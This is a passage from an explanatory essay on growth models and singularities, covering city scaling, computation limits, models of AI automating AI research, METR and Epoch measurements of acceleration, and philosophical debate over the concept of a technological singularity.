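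Each doubling also takes longer than the last, because the radius has to increase by 26 per cent each time. After 1,000 years of expansion at the speed of light, the next doubling takes 260 years. After a million years, it takes 260,000.

Even cubic growth cannot continue forever. Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagined self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into energy and beam it home. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, everything beyond a certain distance is permanently out of reach. The machines could therefore collect only a finite amount of energy, enough to process about 10^120 bits.

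Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot last more than 600 years. At 18 months per doubling, that is enough time for 400 doublings, which lead from a single bit to about 10^120 bits. Exponential growth would have to give way to cubic growth much sooner, because the machines would need billions of years to collect the energy for that much computation and could travel at most 600 light-years in 600 years.

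### Can innovation keep postponing the date?

Limits on resources might matter less if people kept finding ways around them. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, argue that cities keep growing because people do this. They found that many quantities in a city are roughly proportional to its population raised to a power, β. For total wages in American cities, β was 1.12, so a city twice as large paid about 2.17 times as much. For new patents, it was 1.27. For quantities such as road surface and the number of petrol stations, it was about 0.8, because people in larger cities share more infrastructure.

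Their growth equation divides a city's resources between supporting its present inhabitants and adding new ones:

dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

Here N is the population, Y0·N^β is what the city produces, R is the yearly cost of supporting one person and E is the cost of adding one. If β is below 1, the population levels off. If β is above 1 and production exceeds the cost of supporting the existing population, the population becomes infinite at a finite date, typically a few decades away for a large city.

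Bettencourt and colleagues expect resources to run short before the singularity, which reduces Y0 in the equation. If production falls below upkeep, the same feedback runs in reverse and the city collapses. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants and starting a new growth curve with a later singular date. The Centre for Liveable Cities' *Growth, Innovation, Economies of Scale and the Pace of Life* quotes the physicist Geoffrey West, a co-author of the 2007 paper, who gives iron, the Industrial Revolution and computers as examples.

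Each new curve starts from a larger population, so its singular date is closer. The time available for the next innovation shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(β−1). Innovation avoids the singularity if these intervals add up to an infinite total, and only postpones it if the total is finite.

Suppose β is 1.15, the first interval is 30 years and the population doubles between innovations. The intervals are then 30, 27, 24.4 years and so on, each about 10 per cent shorter than the last. They add up to about 304 years. The city would need infinitely many major innovations within that time, so innovation has only moved the singular date from year 30 to year 304. With a β of 1.09, the total is about 500 years.

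If the city adds the same number of people between innovations instead of doubling, the intervals between innovations shrink so slowly that their total is infinite, but the population grows only a little faster than in a straight line. The city also avoids the singularity if each innovation changes the constants enough to keep the intervals the same length, in which case a city that doubles each time grows exponentially. Raising production (Y0) alone wards off collapse, but in the equation it brings the singular date closer.

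If major innovations must be at least ten years apart, the doubling city will need them faster than they can arrive after about 207 years. By then its population has grown 2,000-fold, so a city of one million would have two billion people. Ordinary limits on land and migration would stop it earlier. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* applies the same argument to whole civilisations to suggest why nobody has found signs of life elsewhere.

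The evidence that real cities follow these cycles is weak. Bettencourt and colleagues show that New York's population went through successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth, which their formula fits well with a β of 1.09. But the city grew from 7.9 million people in 1950 to only 8.8 million in 2020, an average of less than 0.2 per cent a year. This could be the stagnation that follows when innovation comes too late, but then the theory is compatible with both accelerating and stagnant growth.

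Their measurement of β is also a problem, because it compares cities of different sizes at one date, whereas the growth equation describes a single city over time. *Scaling trajectories of cities* tested the difference in Sweden and found that wages rose more steeply as a city grew than the comparison between cities implied. A β measured across cities is therefore a poor basis for calculating when a particular city would need its next innovation. The Swedish results still support a β above 1, though less reliably for places with fewer than 75,000 inhabitants.

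### From acceleration to a plateau

A single process can run into a speed limit first and a ceiling later. Ord describes how this could happen if AI systems take over AI research:

1. People do the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems do more and more of the work, and the generation time falls towards the speed of machines. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.
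3. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each turn of the loop still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

The worked case gives a rough comparison of the last three phases. With a minimum doubling time of one year and a ceiling of one million, x follows the hyperbola until year 18, grows exponentially until about year 34 and then levels off. The faster-than-exponential phase takes about half of the time but contributes only about three of the 20 doublings. Most of the doublings happen in the exponential phase, when the growth rate is constant.

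The plateau could be much lower than physics allows. Progress might stop at the best possible silicon chip or neural network, at the limits of the available training data, or because of a weakness in the AI system that started the process. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Different intelligence explosions might therefore end at different levels.

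In the worked case, the ceiling of one million slows growth by only one part in ten billion when x is 10, so measurements at that stage would not reveal the ceiling.

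## Do models of self-improving AI contain a singularity, and does the evidence fit them?

In the standard model of AI doing AI research, progress becomes infinite at a finite date if each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. Estimates differ on which of these two effects is larger. AI progress accelerated in 2026, but the measurements fit several kinds of curve, only some of which become infinite.

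### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the model's central equation in 1995, to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to a steadily growing number of researchers.

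Now suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how Davidson, Halperin and colleagues adapt Jones's equation to this case. They let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power can supply. If C is the computing power available for research, then L = C·A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

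dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the power law with r = 1 + λ − β. It has a singular date when λ is greater than β.

In an example with λ = 0.6, efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows by 100 per cent a year. If β = 0.4, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If β = 0.8, r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 per cent.

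| Year | β = 0.8 (r = 0.8) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.4 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

Automation can greatly speed up progress even when r is below 1. Suppose that β is 0.8 and computing power grows at a steady percentage rate instead of staying fixed. Efficiency eventually grows exponentially, at three times the rate of computing power. If people did the research, efficiency would grow only three quarters as fast as the number of researchers. So if computing power and the number of researchers grow at the same rate, full automation permanently quadruples efficiency's growth rate without producing a singular date. Evidence that AI has sped up AI research is therefore not evidence that r is above 1.

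The model also leaves out gains in intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. However, even unlimited computing power might not make present types of AI good at everything. Much of their recent progress comes from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and progress may stall on other tasks.

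### Two kinds of growth explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two kinds of explosive growth that automation could cause. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

A Type I explosion can occur if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate. Output is then A·K, where K is the stock of machines. If people invest a constant share s of output in new machines, and we ignore wear, then

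dK/dt = s·A·K

The growth rate of K is s·A, which rises exponentially, so K grows double-exponentially. If the growth rate starts at 5 per cent a year and technology improves by 2 per cent a year, then after a century the stock of machines is growing at about 37 per cent a year and is about 9 million times its original size.

A Type II explosion can occur if machines also do the research. When the number of machines grows in proportion to technology and λ is 1, Jones's equation gives r = 2 − β, so technology becomes infinite at a finite date if β is below 1.

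Extending automation from production to research can thus add a singular date, but only if better technology quickly leads to more research. Aghion and his co-authors give reasons why it might not.

### Tasks that stay slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI takes over tasks that account for 90 of them. However fast the AI becomes, people still need 10 hours for the rest, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. If the standard model included this limit, extra AI labour would eventually stop speeding up research. The exponent would fall from 1 + λ − β to 1 − β, which is below 1, and the model would no longer reach infinity at a finite date.

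Further automation can raise this limit. If the human part halves every year, from 10 hours to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the maximum speed doubles every year, which is exponential growth. Research speed could become infinite only if the human part reached zero.

People still do much of the work at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents working alone succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. By kind of work, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company has not reached the point where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

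Computing power could be another bottleneck, because AI researchers test ideas by training models on expensive chips. Suppose, for example, that research output is 2/(1/L + 1/C), where L is research labor and C is computing power, and that C stays at 1. Output is 1 when L is 1 and about 1.8 when L is 10, but it stays below 2 however large L becomes.

The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, as in the illustration, where it is 1/2, output has a limit however much labour is added. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate was about 2.6, which would mean no bottleneck. When they allowed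 for the growing size of the leading models, and so of realistic experiments, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean a severe bottleneck.

The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, fixed computing power limits progress much less. But if they have to test ideas at the size of the latest models, experiments grow along with the models, which cancels the gain in efficiency.

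Computing power need not stay fixed either. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* considers AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks in every sector, including research. This raises output, and companies can spend some of the extra output on more computing power. Partial automation of the whole economy could then strengthen the loop, though this requires building chip factories and power stations, which takes years.

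### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β instead of measuring each exponent. If research labour grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast, so it doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour. If the ratio is above 1, efficiency in the fully automated model becomes infinite at a finite date.

The ratio differs widely between fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 and compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its results. Their figures imply a ratio of about 5 for the number of transistors on a chip and about a third for the productivity of the whole US economy.

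For software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) surveyed methods of estimating the ratio and tried them on several fields. They estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development effort is unusually well recorded. Their estimates for computer vision and for programs that solve logic problems were above 1 but much less precise. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) drew on this evidence and concluded that AI software could plausibly improve at an accelerating pace once AI systems do all the research. In a related analysis, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for the ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

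If λ is 0.6, that range of ratios gives values of r from 0.1 to 1.43, with a central value of 1.1. If efficiency again starts by growing at 100 per cent a year, the singular date is about 2.3 years away at the top of the range and 10 years away at the central value, while at the bottom of the range there is no singular date.

Even the central value depends on how researchers account for computing power. AI companies have added staff and chips at the same time, and a calculation that credits all the progress to staff overestimates λ. If staff and chips grew equally fast and contributed equally, the true λ would be half the estimate, and a ratio of 1.2 would become 0.6. This correction matters only if extra AI labour can't replace experiments, which is again the compute bottleneck.

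Cunningham and one of his co-authors on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a note published by METR (2026), they call the paper's parameter estimates "very loose". They write that the most uncertain link is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

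METR has tried to measure this link directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the 33-fold speed-up took roughly 5,600 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

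METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs to improve on an already highly optimised version. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. A person would achieve a similar gain for $2,500 to $3,750, so at the full budget even the best models were not yet cheaper than people on this task. Both models are now several releases old. METR (2026) also notes that staff at AI companies report being two to four times as productive with AI, but recommends treating these reports with great caution.

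### Time horizons and the AI 2027 curve

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by timing people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming. In the original result, the horizon doubled about every seven months, according to IEEE Spectrum.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, relied partly on this trend. In one of the curves in its timelines forecast, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and about 3.6 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into the first 45 months. The forecast combined this curve with an ordinary exponential and a slower curve.

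The blogger titotal objected that the shape chosen for this curve makes it become infinite whatever the data show. The time until the singularity is always ten times the length of the first doubling, regardless of the present time horizon.

The choice of curve affects forecasts well before the singular date. On the accelerating curve, an AI with a horizon of one hour would take about 24 months to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. An AI that started with a horizon of one minute would need only about 10 months more. On an exponential with a fixed 4.5-month doubling time, the lower starting point would add 27 months. A 60-fold error in measuring today's AI would therefore shift the accelerating curve's forecast by only about 10 months, which is strange for a forecast based on that measurement.

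Lifland accepted some of the criticism but defended the idea that each doubling should take less time than the last. If AI systems become at least as good as people at tasks of every length, their time horizon will be infinite, which exponential growth can't reach in a finite time. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives a similar reason why many people expect faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that has learnt to plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks lasting weeks can probably apply the same skills to tasks lasting months.

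In December 2025 the AI 2027 group replaced the forecast with a model in which the horizon depends on inputs to AI development instead of the date. Its predicted date for fully automated coding is about three years later than the original's, mostly because it assumes AI will speed up research less before then.

Lifland's argument supports an infinite time horizon, which doesn't require infinite ability. METR's method fits a curve in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. The table shows what happens if an AI that succeeds at 90 per cent of one-minute tasks improves only by reducing that amount.

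| Fall in log-odds per doubling of task length | Success at one minute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 0.2 | 90% | 34 hours |
| 0.1 | 90% | 8 years |
| 0 | 90% | infinite |

In the last row the AI still fails one task in ten, but its success rate no longer depends on task length, so it never drops to 50 per cent. A stricter horizon requiring near-perfect success would become infinite only if the AI became almost perfectly reliable at the tested tasks. Ord points out that in either case the AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity. He also doubts that an infinite horizon could drive an explosion, because a longer horizon does not by itself make research faster.

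The time horizon is also too noisy to show which curve it follows. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Between successive releases, the average doubling time fell from about six months to just under four and then to three. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. The last doubling time would be about six weeks if the horizon were 66 hours, but about eight months if it were 5 hours, which would mean progress had slowed.

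Agents succeed less often on real work than the benchmark suggests. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents failed at more than half of tasks that would take two to four hours, although METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Four months is a short period, but the comparison makes it risky to infer the date of a singularity from the benchmark.

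### Did progress accelerate, and along which curve?

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, compares the curves most directly. It fits eight curves to each of four measures of AI ability, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a particular date. It fits each curve to early data and checks how well it predicts the following six months.

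Three of the four measures showed acceleration, while the fourth, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, did not. Two straight lines predicted those three best, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. One of the three was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, for which a straight line means exponential growth, so the simplest reading is that growth switched from one exponential to another two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

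Epoch AI's data end in April. Later in the year, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the estimate's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the published version of METR's analysis leaves out some key findings. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR's researchers thought that about 80 per cent of the acceleration could be due to using AI in research.

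If that is right, the feedback loop is already working, though r could still be above or below 1. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company's progress was close to a straight line before and after its speedup. Anthropic may have made the same change later. A singular date would require the pace to keep rising, and one increase per company does not show that.

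OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss show a sharper change. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' losses on a fixed sample of the company's own code, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

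Loss is a poor test for a singularity because it can't fall below zero, and in practice its floor is higher because no one can predict text perfectly. One could instead measure progress by 1/(loss − floor), which becomes infinite when the loss reaches its floor. If the loss falls in a straight line, this measure follows a hyperbola. If a loss of 0.76 kept falling at the 2026 rate, the measure would become infinite in about a year with a floor of 0.6, or in about three years with a floor of 0.3. OpenAI does not know where the floor is, and a model that reached it would only have become as good as possible at predicting this sample of code.

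The cause of the faster fall is also uncertain. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research all at once, which would produce a burst of progress without any feedback loop. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ord has said that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact.

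Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes an AI system capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. In Kaplan's comparison, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

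A test of research skill comes closer to measuring the quantity in the standard model. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Sherburn compared how much computing power the models and human experts needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a range from 1.15 to 4.37.

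The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Yet the final scores in the same tests doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One possible reason is that scores rise slowly with extra computing power, so a slightly better score corresponds to a large reduction in the computing power needed. Whether research skill accelerated therefore depends on which measure is used. Even the efficiency figures show only one exponential followed by a faster one. With less than a year of data since the change, and a range of 1.7 to 5 months for the new doubling time, they can't show whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

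This measure could also become infinite harmlessly, because a model that guessed the best solution without running any experiments would use no experimental computing power and so be infinitely efficient on the test. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) adds that the problems were designed to give quick, easily checked results, and that the models did not have to train a successor or decide which problems were worth studying.

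### How long does one turn of the loop take?

Ord's theorem implies that none of these growth rates could establish the date of a singularity without evidence that generation times are shrinking towards zero. Ord proposes requiring AI companies to report how long they take to develop each new generation, especially for pretraining and for the later training on checkable tasks. Public estimates are rough. gw puts the gap between OpenAI's model of about March 2026 and the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra at five to six months, and says outsiders usually estimate three to four months for the largest training runs.

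The time between releases doesn't measure how long a company takes to turn what it learnt from one model into the next, because companies work on several models at once. A company that released a model every month could still need six months to do this.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how a loop can stay slow even when one part becomes very fast. By March 2026, a training run took about two minutes, but volunteers had set 78 records in about 22 months, an average of one every nine days. Most of the time went into finding ideas, including many that failed. AI systems might find ideas faster, and training would then become the slow part again.

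Eth and Davidson considered whether AI could shorten training as well. Generation times would meet Ord's condition if each generation sped up its successor's training by a large enough factor, but Eth and Davidson do not suggest that such improvements could continue indefinitely.

### What modellers expect before the singular date

Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone in the field believes an AI's capability will become infinite in finite time. Modellers typically expect their equations to stop matching reality before t*. They use a hyperbola because it might describe part of the growth better than an exponential.

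Modellers' forecasts from these equations are therefore finite. Davidson and Houlden's model limits how far software can improve, and the returns to research fall as software approaches that limit. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

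## Does the technological singularity depend on a mathematical one?

Most forecasts of a technological singularity require only that machine ability rise far enough and fast enough to transform the world, which can happen without any quantity becoming infinite. Some critics argue that the concept fails without an infinity, while a few modellers keep the infinity because it makes the definition exact.

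### A trilemma about the concept

In 2023 the journal Philosophy & Technology published a criticism of "singularitarianism", the view that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. The argument has four premises:

1. The concept of a technological singularity is literal, metaphorical or nonsensical.
2. If it is literal, the singularity is an artefact of mathematics that appears in theory but probably never in nature.
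3. If it is metaphorical, the data fit the forecast no better than they fit rival forecasts.
4. If it is nonsensical, the claims that a singularity is coming and that people should prepare for it are meaningless.

Whichever option singularitarians choose, they end up with something they do not want. The author concludes that people should stop using the concept.

One of the author's examples for the literal reading is water circling a drain. A rough formula gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so the formula makes the speed infinite at the centre. If the water moves at 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres out, it would reach the speed of light 0.03 nanometres from the centre, a distance smaller than an atom, but the formula fails long before the water gets that close.

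Real quantities do stay finite, but calling a mathematical singularity an "artefact" is too dismissive. The neck of a falling drop breaks at about the time its equations give for the singularity, although the pressure never becomes infinite. A growth model could be equally informative about machine intelligence if there were good evidence for the model. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, expects the laws of physics to prevent a strict singularity. He adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still be a reasonable approximation to one.

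Chalmers takes a similar position, writing that a process limited by physics would be "similar enough that the name is not altogether inappropriate". The trilemma's author objects that Chalmers must mean either a real infinity, which will not happen, or a metaphor. But the claim that computers will become a million times faster within four years is neither, since it involves no infinity and anyone could check it four years later.

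The metaphorical reading faces a different objection. Its supporters often extrapolate trends such as the doubling of computing power, but natural growth tends to follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first. The author is right that early data cannot distinguish the two. If an exponential and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of one million both start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, the S-shaped curve is only 0.1 per cent lower when the exponential reaches 1,000.

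This is a good reason to distrust anyone who reads a date off a trend. It does not refute the forecast, because the S-shaped curve in the example has also grown a thousandfold and can still grow a thousandfold more. The forecast depends on how far the ceiling lies above human ability, which can't be determined from the general rule that growth levels off. The objection also doesn't affect Good's argument, which is based on machines designing better machines rather than on extrapolating a trend.

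The charge that "singularity" is nonsense rests on how many meanings people have given the word. The economist Robin Hanson also applies it to the beginnings of farming and industry, and the author compares him to Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who makes words mean whatever he likes. But a word can have many meanings without being meaningless. Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence came with a deadline, so events can refute it. The author also accepts that machines could reach superhuman intelligence whether or not the concept makes sense. Giving up the word might prevent some confusion, but it wouldn't change the forecast.

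### Defining the singularity by its effects

The best reply to the trilemma is to define the singularity by what happens instead of by the shape of a curve, and two such definitions don't mention infinity. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers calls the singularity a rapid increase to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. The newsletter article *Are we just 18 months away from everything* defines it as economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics start to fail.

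Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, finds three features in all careful accounts of the technological singularity: acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. Even Thorstad, who thinks the case for the singularity hypothesis is thin, does not make the hypothesis depend on a date when a variable becomes infinite. According to an online *Summary* of his argument, the growth can be exponential or hyperbolic.

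But these definitions are vague. Eden notes that the turning point could last a few hours or several decades. He also describes the physicist Eric Chaisson as accepting acceleration and superintelligence but seeing no reason to rank this step above earlier ones in the history of the universe. Two people could therefore agree about everything machines will do and still disagree about whether it amounts to a singularity. A forecaster can reduce the vagueness by naming a measurable threshold, such as a particular rate of economic growth.

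### Is the singularity always near?

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that the singularity is an illusion created by charts. Suppose that a quantity doubles every ten years, and that someone in 1900 plots it on a chart just tall enough for the latest value. The curve reaches a quarter of the chart's height in 1880 and half in 1890, and is almost flat further back, so it seems to take off in 1900. A new chart drawn the same way in 2000 has the same shape, but now the take-off is in 2000 and the years around 1900 are almost flat, so the singularity is always near and never arrives.

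Kelly is right about exponentials. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) notes that many proponents of the technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity.

A hyperbola's equation, by contrast, fixes the date when it becomes infinite, so that date does not depend on when someone draws the chart. The table compares an exponential that doubles every ten years with the hyperbola from the worked example, which becomes infinite at year 20.

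| Year of the chart | Exponential: share of its height gained in the last five years | Hyperbola: share of its height gained in the last five years | Years left before the hyperbola's singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 25% | 15 |
| 10 | 29% | 33% | 10 |
| 15 | 29% | 50% | 5 |
| 19 | 29% | 83% | 1 |

An exponential curve has the same shape for every observer, but a hyperbolic curve gets steeper from one chart to the next. Observers with imperfect data may estimate the date of its singularity badly and revise their estimates as new data arrive, but if the growth is hyperbolic, the date is fixed. A fixed date also makes a hyperbolic forecast easier to refute. The population curve of 1960 became infinite in November 2026, and the real population had fallen far below the curve years before then.

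Kelly's main example is Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones. Kelly calls the chart exponential, but the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola. His conclusion still holds for the chart, but for a different reason. People choose milestones in a way that tends to place the singular date of each new list close to the compiler's own time.

Kelly also objects that intelligence may not be enough to create greater intelligence, whatever the shape of the curve. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but can't make a mind more intelligent than its own. People might have the same limitation, or they might build a more intelligent machine that can't build a better one. Either limitation would stop Good's series of machines at the start, so this objection is a more serious problem for his argument than the absence of an infinity.

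### Kurzweil's model has no singular date

Kurzweil popularised the technological singularity but did not expect a mathematical one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec in which Kurzweil proposed that a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to x·log x. This rule produces double-exponential growth, which is finite at every date. Kurzweil thought such growth was already visible in the long-run data.

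In one of Moravec's models, growth is instead proportional to x². If x rises from 1,000 to one million, growth becomes a million times faster in Moravec's model but only 2,000 times faster in Kurzweil's. This difference is why x becomes infinite at a finite date in Moravec's model but not in Kurzweil's.

Kurzweil preferred his version partly because it avoids infinity. He found it hard to explain how people could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". According to the trilemma argument, Kurzweil is committed to a literal singularity anyway, because the curve that best fits his milestone chart becomes infinite in 2029. But someone else fitted that curve, which does not bind him to its prediction, and his own growth equation rules out the infinity.

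### Can information escape the limits to growth?

Heylighen extrapolates curves to a date at which they become infinite, but he reads that date as a sign of a transition. On Principia Cybernetica Web, he uses world population as an example. Population could never have become infinite, but the slowdown in its growth was revolutionary because it ended a trend that had lasted for all of human history. In a later paper, he compares the coming transition to the point in evolution when single cells began to form multicellular organisms. He expects people and their technology to form a "global brain", and is much less sure of the date, around 2040, than of the transition itself.

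He also argues that because intelligence, information and innovation are not material, running out of resources does not limit them. In his view, they could reach values that are infinite "for all practical purposes", though not actually infinite.

There is some truth in this. Any number of people can use the same recipe, while food feeds only the person who eats it. Information technology has also grown far more than any population could. Heylighen estimates that a courier on horseback carried a letter at about 0.03 bits per second, while optical fibres carry billions, an increase of roughly 100 billion times in 200 years.

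People and machines need matter and energy to store, send and process information. A memory with a finite number of parts can be in only a finite number of states, and Krauss and Starkman's limit of about 10^120 bits applies to information processing whatever the software. Heylighen mentions an "information singularity", proposed by Jacques Vallée, at which all information would be available everywhere at once. But a signal at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth. A person reading a web page would not notice the delay, but a computer could do a lot of work in that time. The finite value that counts as infinite for practical purposes therefore depends on the user.

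More information does not necessarily mean more knowledge, either. Hutter points out that a library of all possible books would contain no information, because a reader would already have to know what the right book says to find it. Heylighen is right that using information does not deplete it, but that removes only one of several limits, and new ideas can still become harder to find.

### The case for the literal definition

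Kendiukhov prefers the literal definition because it is less ambiguous. He distinguishes a "weak singularity", in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong singularity", in which it approaches infinity at a finite date. People disagree about how to measure intelligence and how much would count as a singularity, but they don't need to agree on a threshold if machine intelligence passes every finite value.

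His basic model shows how the two definitions are related. Machine intelligence starts at 1 and doubles every 18 months, while human intelligence stays at 100. Machines reach the human level after about ten years and then take over the design of their successors. Machine intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own square and becomes infinite about 2.2 years later.

The strong definition makes the event exact but the date no more certain, because the date still depends on the human level. Kendiukhov cites estimates of the brain's computing power from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, compared with about 10^17 for a leading supercomputer at the time. With the highest estimate, his model becomes infinite about 42 years after that comparison; with the lowest, about 15 years before it. He offers these figures only as an illustration.

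Although he supports the strong definition, he also accepts that machine intelligence can't really become infinite. But if it stops at a finite level, people again have to decide which thresholds matter, and the strong definition loses the advantage of being exact.

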